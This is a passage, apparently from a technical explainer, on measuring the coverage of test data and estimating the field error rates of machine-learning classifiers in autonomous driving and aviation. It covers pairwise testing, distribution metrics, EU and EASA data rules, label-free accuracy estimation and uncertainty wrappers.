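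Combinatorial testing sets a smaller target, requiring every combination of levels for every set of $t$ factors to appear in at least one test. Pairwise testing is the case $t=2$. Ten four-level factors form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 in all, and a single test covers 45 of them. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines $t$-way coverage as the share of valid $t$-way combinations that appear in a dataset.

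### Forty pairs in six tests

Covering every combination of five two-level factors requires $2^5 = 32$ tests, but covering every pair of values requires only six. The factors form 10 pairs, each with four possible pairs of values, so there are 40 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so four tests would be enough only if they never repeated a pair, which is impossible with five factors.

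| Test | Light | Weather | Road | Pedestrian | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Urban | In full view | Light |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Urban | Partly hidden | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Rain | Urban | In full view | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Rural | In full view | Light |
| 5 | Day | Rain | Rural | Partly hidden | Light |
| 6 | Day | Dry | Rural | Partly hidden | Dark |

Anyone can check the table by choosing two columns and looking for all four pairs. For light and weather, test 1 has day and dry, test 2 has night and dry, test 3 has night and rain, and test 5 has day and rain.

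This kind of arithmetic is also useful for checking published claims. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes 25 scenarios as covering every pair of levels for the six factors above. But six appearances and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and a scenario with one pedestrian can contain only one of them. The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair unless the team ruled some out.

### What a tester does about a gap

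Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrian images, which the tester sorts by light and weather.

| Invented counts | Dry | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5,200 | 900 | 60 | 240 |
| Dusk | 700 | 110 | 8 | 30 |
| Night | 2,300 | 380 | **0** | 72 |

The set covers 11 of the 12 pairs, or 92%, and has no images of fog at night. The tester first checks that this combination can occur and belongs to the ODD. If so, the cheapest remedy is to search the unlabelled recordings for foggy nights, and the next cheapest is to send out a vehicle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of trips as an optimisation problem in which the developer wants to fill the most gaps with the fewest kilometres.

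Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to record on purpose. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling such gaps with synthetic images. If no remedy works, the manufacturer can exclude a condition such as fog at night from the operational design domain (ODD), but the vehicle must then be able to recognise that condition and stop automated driving.

Fog at dusk counts as covered with eight images, but even if the classifier gets all eight right, its true error rate there could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent images without a failure, or 3,588 for the whole table. For all 2,430 combinations of the braking system's factors, the total would be more than 700,000. Testers who want a separate error rate for each condition therefore have to keep the list of conditions short.

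### Measuring coverage in image datasets

Gladisch and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated scene in which a child crosses in front of a car at a junction. Their model has ten factors. Four are the time of day (4 levels), the state of the road surface (5), the sky (3) and the road user's posture (3). The other six have two levels each and include fog, rain, shadows on the road and the road user's contrast with the background. The factors give 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after the team added a rule that wet and icy roads always reflect light.

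A free program called PICT covered all 321 valid pairs with 21 tests. At least 20 tests were necessary because time of day and road surface alone form 20 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them. The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 pairs (54.5%), and PICT added 15 more to cover the rest.

Choosing tests at random was much less efficient. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. These tests gave every level of a factor the same chance of being chosen, whereas some conditions are rarer than others on real roads. If a pair occurs in one image in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent random images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

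The team then measured two public datasets of street images. Neither had detailed records of the conditions, so the team used the objects in each image as factors. Cityscapes has 34 object classes, each either present or absent in an image. That makes 17 billion possible combinations but only 2,244 pairs of settings, which 13 well-chosen images could cover.

| Dataset | Images | Factors | Pairs | Coverage |
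|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

The Cityscapes validation images contain no tunnels, so they can't be used to test how a model performs in one. But most of the pairs missing from the training images have little to do with driving. Three of the 34 classes have the same value in every image: the recording car, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. They account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be above 98%.

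None of the 34 factors describes light or weather, so the coverage would be the same even if every image were taken on a clear afternoon. The study shows that pairwise coverage is practical to measure and improve. It did not test whether a classifier that passes a test with higher coverage makes fewer errors in the field.

### Three factors together, and factors nobody listed

In the earlier example, the classifier missed a pedestrian on a wet night when a parked van hid his legs. The six tests above include night with rain, night with a partly hidden pedestrian, and rain with a partly hidden pedestrian, but none combines all three. A classifier that always fails when all three coincide could therefore pass every test. If 2% of pedestrian scenes in the field combine all three, its field error rate on pedestrians is at least 2%. Pairwise coverage doesn't limit how common such scenes are, so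 the error rate could be higher.

The six tests contain 55 of the 80 possible triples. Testers can require every triple instead, but that takes more tests. In Gladisch and colleagues' ten-factor model, it takes 73 tests rather than 21, and covering every combination of eight factors takes 4,393.

A pair of conditions may also appear in only one setting. Night and a partly hidden pedestrian occur together only in test 2, where the road is dry and urban and the pedestrian wears dark clothing. More images of test 2 would give a precise error rate for that setting, but not for partly hidden pedestrians at night in general.

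The usual argument for pairwise testing is that most faults involve only one or two factors. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software as evidence. In such software, a fault often sits in a branch of the code that runs when one or two inputs meet a condition. A neural network has no such branches and combines thousands of pixels at once, so the evidence may not apply to it.

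Some failures may depend on several conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues give a camera's failure to recognise a white truck as an example of several conditions contributing to an accident. Metzen (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used combinatorial testing to choose text descriptions, generated images from them and looked for descriptions on which a classifier did badly. RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023) reports that the classifier VGG16 had a systematic error on rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest. That description combines five attributes, though the error may not depend on all five.

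An unlisted factor is harder to deal with, because no value of $t$ helps. If nobody lists lens dirt as a factor, every test may use a clean lens and coverage can still reach 100%. Gladisch and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this problem. They generated 420 tests that covered all 6,604 pairs in a 15-factor model of roads and lanes, then added road friction, with four levels, as a sixteenth factor. All the existing tests had normal friction, so coverage fell from 100% to about 95% of the new 7,088 pairs. The team needed 63 more tests to restore full coverage.

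A drop in coverage can still be a warning. Cody (2020), in *Certification in Operational Environments*, describes a model that learned to detect aircraft in images from Southern California and did significantly worse in Northern California. Cody proposes comparing the combinations present in the two regions to anticipate a drop in performance before deployment. Later findings on how well coverage predicts errors have varied by dataset.

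### Filled bins and wrong proportions

A team at the German Aerospace Center examined coverage and proportions together in the August 2026 case study *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. The study covers two neural networks that help pilots avoid another aircraft. One advises turns, and the other advises climbs or descents. Their inputs are numbers, such as relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, rather than images. Using 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data, the team divided the range of each input into bins, usually 100, and compared the share of data in each bin with a target share.

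They began with the chi-squared test, one of the methods that European aviation guidance suggests. For $n$ observations, with observed share $q_i$ and target share $p_i$ in bin $i$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n\sum_i \frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

For a given mismatch, the statistic grows in proportion to $n$, but the threshold for rejecting the data depends only on the number of bins. Suppose the target is 30% night and the data contain 29.8%. With 1,000 observations the statistic is 0.02, far below the threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million it is 37.5, so the test rejects the data. In the case study, the test rejected the time to closest approach at every number of bins, although these data were almost exactly as uniform as the team intended. The team attributes this to the sample size. Dependence may also have contributed, because the test assumes independent observations and rows from the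 same simulated flight are related.

The team replaced the test with two measures that don't grow with the sample. Cramér's V, in the form they print, is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Both measures are zero when the data match the target. A third measure, bin coverage, is the share of bins that contain any data. The table shows all three for the previous section's example, in which rainy nights made up 10% of the field but only 2% of the test set. The last column replaces the test set's rainy nights with dry days.

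| Measure | 2% rainy nights | No rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| Bin coverage | 100% | 75% |
| KL divergence | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Cramér's V | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Bin coverage detects only the empty bin. KL divergence increases most where the target has a substantial share and the data have little or nothing. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the team substitutes a share of one in a million, and the resulting KL divergence of 1.15 depends heavily on that choice. Cramér's V measures the overall size of the mismatch and barely changes when a small share drops to zero.

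In the case study, relative altitude had data in 90% of its bins but a KL divergence of 1.04, which is a failure on the team's scale. The data lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The choice of target may explain part of this mismatch, since the team based it on expert judgement and acknowledges that realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude.

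The team's scale rates the same data as "good" on Cramér's V, at 0.17, but the published values of V are probably too small. For the time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, which by the printed formula means a chi-squared statistic of at most 3.3. Chance alone produces about 99 with 100 bins, so the test would not have rejected the data. In the paper's discussion, V is also divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), which would make it about ten times smaller. If the team calculated it that way, the printed formula gives about 1.7 for relative altitude instead of 0.17, and the data fail on both measures.

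### Combinations that the data leave empty

The case study checks each input separately, and its criterion doesn't yet address combinations of inputs, a limitation stated in the study. A dataset could therefore match its targets for both light and weather without containing a single rainy night.

In a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), the same five researchers propose a method that requires data in every feasible combination of bins, not just every pair. They applied it to the network that advises climbs and descents, whose five inputs have about 55 million combinations. They treated two inputs as fixed, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which left 100 bins of altitude, 32 of vertical speed and 60 of time, or 192,000 combinations.

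Two physical rules reduced the number further by removing cases in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time remaining or are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, and the simulated data, again 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. The team had not designed the simulations for coverage. The method lists the missing combinations, which can be used to create new simulations.

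The paper claims that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but the second rule makes this doubtful. If an aircraft is below another and descending, the danger is that the network wrongly tells it to climb, and only a test that includes that state would reveal the mistake. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a single scenario is enough to cover a combination, and that covering it doesn't show that the network behaves correctly there.

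### What the rules require of test data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects both coverage and suitable proportions. According to the two aviation papers, its 2024 guidance calls for developers to specify how complete and representative their data must be and to confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD, in addition to sampling from a prescribed distribution, as mentioned earlier. EASA also anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters. It sets no numerical thresholds, so the ratings in the case study are the team's own.

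EASA is still writing the rules based on this guidance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a generic framework and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will apply it to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* gives developers a grid for choosing methods to check completeness and representativeness.

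For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Under the standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known hazardous scenarios, and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Deliberately covering the operating conditions helps developers test the known scenarios, but it isn't enough to show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't prescribe a coverage percentage for image datasets.

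Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. EASA's guidance also calls for representativeness and completeness, but neither document specifies how much of either is enough.

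Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I from 2 August 2028.

Neither date makes Article 10 directly binding on car or aircraft manufacturers, because Section A doesn't include the laws under which the EU approves road vehicles and aircraft. Instead, the Act amends those laws to make the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the Omnibus's own aviation amendments as a way to apply the requirements consistently in aviation. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport-technology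 partnership ERTICO, gives vehicle safety components as an example of products that must comply from August 2028, but omits that this date applies only to products covered by the laws in Section A. ERTICO's other example, traffic management infrastructure, is one of the stand-alone systems, so a roadside classifier that helps manage traffic could have to meet Article 10 from December 2027, while the classifier in a passing car would not.

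## Third view: estimate field accuracy from unlabelled field data

A fleet of vehicles can record far more images than anyone can afford to label. Supporters of the third view therefore use unlabelled field images to correct the test score. These images contain the field conditions in their real proportions. Testers can also repeat the calculation every week and notice a decline when winter comes, without waiting for labels.

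Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, asked whether a classifier's accuracy on a test set can be estimated without test labels. Unlabelled data is not enough in general, so every method needs an assumption about what stays the same between the test and the field. The methods also start from a score measured on labelled test data, which means they address the shift term but do not correct any label errors in that data.

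### Reweighting the test cases

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the frequency of the inputs changes. Let $p_T(x)$ and $p_F(x)$ be the probability densities of input $x$ in the test population and in the field, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gets $x$ wrong. Under covariate shift $r(x)$ is the same in both, so

$$e_F = \int p_F(x)\,r(x)\,dx = \int p_T(x)\,\frac{p_F(x)}{p_T(x)}\,r(x)\,dx.$$

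The second integral is an average over the test population in which each case has the weight $w(x) = p_F(x)/p_T(x)$. With $n$ test cases, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the misclassified cases divided by $n$.

In the earlier day-and-night example, 10% of test images and 30% of field images were taken at night, so each night image has a weight of 3 and each day image a weight of 0.78. The classifier gets 36 day images and 24 night images wrong among 2,000 test images. The estimated error rate is therefore (36 × 0.78 + 24 × 3)/2,000 = 5.0%, which equals the true field error rate. This is the weighted estimator of the first view, except that an engineer can, in principle, calculate the weights from the images without naming any strata. For example, they can train a second model to tell test images from field images. If that model is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image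 three-to-one odds of coming from the field, the image's weight is 3.

The weights become extreme when the field contains many images of a kind that is rare in the test set. Suppose foggy nights make up 5% of field images but only 2 of the 2,000 test images. Each of the two then has a weight of 50 and adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate if misclassified, so foggy nights can only contribute 0, 2.5 or 5 points. Capping the weights would make the estimate steadier but would count foggy nights too little. A new camera can make the weights useless, because the second model may then recognise every field image by its colours and give the test images weights close to zero.

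A simpler version sorts images by the classifier's own confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of its confident outputs and 32% of its unconfident ones. If unconfident outputs make up 10% of the test set, its error rate there is 5.0%. If they make up 25% of the field outputs, its estimated field error rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 32% = 9.5%. This version needs a stronger assumption, that the error rate at each level of confidence is the same in the field as on the test set. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested it as a baseline for their own method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The baseline's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 2 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset.

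### Inferring how common each class is

Under label shift, the classifier should detect the same share of pedestrians as before, however common they are. Suppose it detects 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is the average of 90% and 95%, or 92.5%. In the field it flags 22% of scenes. If a share $\pi$ of field scenes contain a pedestrian, then

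$$0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi) = 0.22, \qquad \pi = \frac{0.22-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.20.$$

The field accuracy is therefore 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 95% = 94%.

With more classes, the engineer records how often the classifier assigns each true class to each output class in a confusion matrix $M$. If $q$ lists the shares of the output classes in the field, the true class shares are $\pi = M^{-1}q$. The field accuracy is the average of the per-class detection rates, weighted by $\pi$, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. In this example, the accuracy stays between 90% and 95% under label shift alone.

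According to Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman's *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, statisticians and epidemiologists had studied this correction thoroughly before machine-learning researchers gave it much attention. The paper tests it with a simple classifier on six public datasets, splitting each one 100 times into test and target sets with different class proportions. The corrected class counts were right on average, but they varied more from split to split than those from a simpler correction that assumes unchanged proportions. When the test or target set was small, the corrected counts could be worse than the uncorrected ones.

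In the pedestrian example, counting flagged scenes gives an estimate of 22% for $\pi$, which is 2 points too high. But if the detection and false-alarm rates came from only 50 scenes of each kind, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points. A 3-point error in $\pi$ would change the accuracy estimate by only 0.15 points, because the two per-class rates are so close.

A change in how pedestrians look is more serious. Suppose half of the field scenes contain a pedestrian, as in the test set, but fog has reduced the detection rate from 90% to 60%. The classifier then flags 32.5% of scenes. An engineer who assumes label shift will conclude that only 32% of scenes contain a pedestrian and that accuracy is 93.4%, but the actual accuracy is 77.5%.

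Assuming covariate shift instead would also change the accuracy estimate. In the balanced test set, the classifier is wrong on 5.3% of the scenes it flags and 9.5% of those it doesn't. If these rates still apply in the original example, where the classifier flags 22% of field scenes, its accuracy is 91.4% instead of 94%. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) offers a method for cases where the labels and a few features shift together, but engineers still have to decide whether the shift has that form.

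In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) estimate class shares more precisely. They first count the classes among the classifier's most confident field outputs, then take the remaining images one at a time, in order of decreasing confidence. For each image, they multiply each class's probability by the ratio of that class's estimated field share to its training share, choose the class with the highest result, and add it to the count. After the last image, they use the resulting shares to reclassify the whole set and count again.

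They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by resampling the test images to change the class proportions. They measured the error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. Under a moderate shift, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration, the root-mean-square error was about 0.024. It was 0.038 for a method based on the confusion matrix and 0.035 for expectation-maximisation, an older method that repeatedly adjusts all the probabilities and averages them. Each class makes up about a tenth of CIFAR-10, so an error of 0.024 in the ratio is roughly a quarter of a percentage point in the class share.

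The advantage depended on first calibrating the classifier's probabilities well. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method was clearly better under the strongest shift. Resampling also leaves the appearance of images within each class unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works in fog.

### Counting low-confidence outputs

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only the classifier's output probabilities:

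1. Give each labelled test image a score for how sure the classifier is. The score can be its highest class probability, or a measure called negative entropy, which is low when the probability is spread over several classes.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of test images scoring below it equals the measured error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled field images. The share scoring below the threshold is the estimated field error rate.

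For example, if a classifier gets 60 of 2,000 test images wrong, the threshold lies just above the 60th-lowest score. If 5% of field images score below it, the estimated error rate is 5%.

The classifier gets some images below the threshold right and some images above it wrong. On the test set, these two groups are the same size by construction. ATC's estimate of field accuracy is exact only if they are also the same size in the field. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of pedestrian, the second group becomes larger than the first and the estimate is too high.

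The 2022 experiments covered photographs, satellite images, microscope images of cells, handwritten digits and two collections of text. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of image network. "Average confidence", the simplest estimate, uses the mean confidence in the field as the estimated accuracy. The team first calibrated the networks on test data.

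| Shift | Average confidence | Weighting by confidence | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, new collections | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial blur and noise | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial blur and noise | 11.9 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subtypes | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
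| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimate in every row, but its error was much larger when a class contained subtypes that the network had not seen in training. On the road, this could happen if a classifier learned "pedestrian" from images of adults and was then used on children. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points cannot support a claim of 99% accuracy, and even the smallest error in the table, 0.8 points, is almost as large as the 1% error rate allowed under that claim.

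### Measuring how often models agree

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses several models instead of one. It builds on an earlier finding that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises almost linearly with accuracy on the original test data. An engineer who knew this line could estimate a model's field accuracy from its test accuracy, but finding the line from accuracies requires field labels. Agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, can be measured without labels.

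The method first measures the agreement of every pair of models on the test data and on the unlabelled field data. It converts these shares with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, because the relation is straighter on that scale. A regression then finds the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ of the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{field agreement}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{test agreement}) + b.$$

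If the pairs lie close to this line, the engineer assumes that accuracy follows the same line and puts each model's test accuracy into it. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the slope was 0.857 and the intercept −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set, the line predicts 88.6% on the new one, close to the 87.9% given by the line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies. A refined version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others.

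The team used at least 150 models for most datasets. On the eight datasets where agreement was close to linear, the refined version's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points, and it was below 1.5 on six of them. On two others, images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, the pairs did not lie on a line, and the errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points. ATC's errors on those two were larger, at about 12 points. ATC also generally did badly on models whose accuracy had dropped a lot, which are the models an engineer most needs to identify.

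Engineers can use versions of a single model saved during training instead of training 150 models. When the team did this, its average errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on a new version of ImageNet.

Engineers can check whether agreement is linear without labels, but they need labels to check whether accuracy follows the same line. Baek and colleagues observed that it did in neural networks, but not in the other kinds of model they tried, such as random forests. Models trained on the same images may also fail on the same inputs. If every model misses pedestrians at a tunnel exit in low sun, they all agree there, so measuring their agreement won't reveal the error.

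### A test on sea radar

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods on data from a real sensor in changing weather. A radar on the Chinese coast at Yantai made 71 recordings of about a minute each over three days in 2022, in seas ranging from fairly calm to rough. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target added to the data. The detectors divide the distance from the radar into range cells and decide whether each contains a target or only clutter (echoes from the waves). The team trained eight detectors, each on part of one recording, and estimated each one's error rate on the other 70 recordings. They used the true labels only to check the estimates.

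Their own estimator assumes that the classes keep the same proportions as in training. It uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the smallest total mismatch. Suppose 20% of training cells contained a target, and the detector processes ten new cells. The estimator matches the ten outputs with two "target" labels and eight "clutter" labels. With two classes, the mismatch between an output and a label is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to that label. The estimator chooses the matching with the smallest total mismatch, and the average mismatch across the ten cells is the estimated error rate.

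If rough seas make the detector give every cell only a 5% probability of containing a target, it misses both targets and its true error rate is 20%. Its average confidence is 95%, which suggests an error rate of 5%. The matching, however, has to label two cells "target", with a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the other eight "clutter", with a mismatch of 0.05 each. The average mismatch is 0.23, so the estimated error rate is 23%.

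A second version follows ATC in setting a threshold on labelled data. It then calculates the share of field cells whose matching cost reaches that threshold, which reduces the influence of a few extreme outputs.

The team grouped recordings by true error rate and gave each group equal weight so that the many easy recordings would not dominate the results. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

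| Method | Target or clutter | Four target types and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Weighting by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| ATC with entropy | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods mostly failed on the recordings where the detector did worst, because its confidence scores stayed high even when it was wrong. An engineer relying on ATC would have had little warning when the detector most needed retraining. The 2022 results on photographs evidently don't hold for every sensor.

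Zang and colleagues also prove two lower bounds. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the class shares in the detector's output and the true class shares. The true error rate is at least $d$. If the class proportions haven't changed since training, the transport estimate is at least $d/2$. The estimate therefore can't be near zero when the detector has almost stopped reporting targets, but the bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can be from the truth. If a detector's false alarms and missed targets are equal in number, $d$ is zero whatever the error rate. The team acknowledges that this method may be unable to identify errors that preserve the class proportions.

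The assumption of constant proportions suits a fixed radar pointed at the same buoys for three days much better than it suits a car. If targets fell from 20% to 5% of cells and a perfect, fully confident detector reported exactly those cells, the matching would still have to assign "target" labels to 20% of cells. It would therefore estimate an error rate of 15% when the true rate was zero.

Correcting for label shift relies on the opposite assumption, that class proportions change while per-class error rates stay the same. The two assumptions give very different error estimates for the pedestrian classifier that flagged 22% of field scenes. If its per-class error rates are unchanged, it is wrong on 6% of scenes. If half of all scenes still contain a pedestrian, it is wrong on at least 28%. Engineers need outside information, such as traffic counts or a small labelled sample, to choose between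 the two assumptions.

### When the number of objects is unknown

The radar detector gives one answer per range cell, so the number of cases is known. An object detector for camera images returns a list of boxes, and a missed object leaves no box and no confidence score. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a set of images and the detector draws 800 boxes, of which 760 are right. Average confidence or ATC, applied to the boxes, might estimate that about 5% are false alarms, but neither method can count the 240 missed pedestrians.

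Importance weighting is the easiest of these methods to apply to object detection. The engineer counts the misses and false alarms in each labelled test image, then weights each image by how common its kind is in the field. This assumes that similar images produce similar numbers of errors. Confusion-matrix correction and optimal transport need a fixed set of cases, so they can be used for a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contains a pedestrian, but not to count missed objects. Agreement between detectors reveals only some errors. A box drawn by only one of two detectors indicates that one of them is wrong, but the comparison can't reveal a pedestrian that both missed.

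Other methods are designed specifically for detectors. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) measures how stable a detector's boxes are when some of the network's internal features are switched off. A regression converts this stability into an estimate of mean average precision, which accounts for missed objects. For vehicles, the regression was fitted to 450 labelled image sets, all altered versions of nine source datasets, and tested on a tenth dataset.

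This approach needs labelled data from many places, and the relation it learns has to hold in the new place. Garg and colleagues fitted a similar regression using changes in a classifier's confidence. On animals of new subtypes, the regression reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC, which uses no regression, had an average error of only 10.2 points.

An older proposal adds a small amount of human checking. In *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, Anirudh and Turaga (2014) had a person look at 5–10% of the samples from a large collection, chosen to preserve its overall make-up, and estimated the share of false detections from them. For missed objects they adapted pooled testing, in which a laboratory estimates how far a disease has spread by mixing samples from several people and testing the mixture once. Their estimates came close to those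 from full labelling.

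## Fourth view: attach an uncertainty to each prediction

Suppose two pedestrian classifiers are each wrong on 1% of field images. The first has the same error rate in all conditions. The second is wrong on 0.2% of images in good weather, which makes up 95% of driving, and on 16.2% in fog and heavy rain. Even a perfect estimate of the field error rate would be the same for both. But a vehicle with the second classifier could slow down in fog and heavy rain, and rely on an error rate of 1 in 500 the rest of the time.

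A vehicle acts on one prediction at a time, so supporters of the fourth view consider an average over a test set the wrong quantity, even when it is correct. They want each output to come with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists what a vehicle could do when the estimate is high: switch to a less capable algorithm with a proven safety record, slow down, ask the driver to take over, or perform an emergency manoeuvre.

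Many classifiers already report a confidence, but in the sea-radar experiment it stayed high on the recordings where the detectors did worst. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, gives one reason to estimate uncertainty with a separate model. An image's low resolution is a good sign that the output may be wrong, but knowing about it doesn't help a network recognise the object, so training often discards this information.

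### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer proposed dividing a model's uncertainty into three layers. The last column of the table approximately matches these layers to Czarnecki and Salay's seven influence factors, based on the definitions.

| Source | What it covers | Influence factors |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Errors due to the model's own limits | Model (F6), gaps in the training data (F2) |
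| Data quality | Additional errors when the input is poor, as in rain or with a dirty lens | Situation (F3), sensor (F4) |
| Scope compliance | Additional errors when the model is in use outside its intended conditions | Operational domain (F7) |

Conceptual uncertainty (F1) and labelling uncertainty (F5) don't have their own rows. Wrong training labels make the model worse, so their effect counts under model fit, but wrong test labels distort the measurement of that fit, which none of the three sources covers.

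Kläs and colleagues treat the "target application scope" as another name for the ODD. A scope can also have a date, as in their example of all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Germany introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 signs in 2017, so a vehicle still driving in Germany could end up outside this scope.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, turned the classification into a method. An uncertainty wrapper is software around an existing classifier that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. For traffic-sign recognition, engineers would build and use one as follows:

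1. They list quality factors, such as rain, darkness and motion blur, and find a way to measure each one in the vehicle. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a second network trained to recognise rain in images.
2. They run the classifier on labelled images and record the quality factors and whether each output was right. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, which splits the images by one factor at a time until each final group, or leaf, contains images with similar error rates.
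3. They run the classifier on a second set of labelled images, which must be representative of the scope and must not have helped to build the tree. From the errors in each leaf they calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
4. They set up a separate check of whether the vehicle is within the scope, for example from its GPS position.
5. In the vehicle, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image, looks up the bound and combines it with the estimated chance of being out of scope.

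The second set of images is needed because the algorithm chooses splits that happen to separate right from wrong outputs in the first set, so error rates estimated from the first set would tend to be too low in the leaves that look safest.

Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* with a classifier that reports a 50 km/h speed limit. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the wrapper gives an error probability below 0.2% for a place in Germany in dry weather. The bound rises to 1.7% at the same place with 7 millimetres of rain per hour, and to 100% in New York, because the classifier is intended for use only in Germany.

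Engineers can read a decision tree and check whether its splits make sense, but the splits also cause abrupt jumps in the estimated uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If the tree has a split at 15 metres, the estimate may change considerably even though the image has hardly changed.

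### Combining the two estimates

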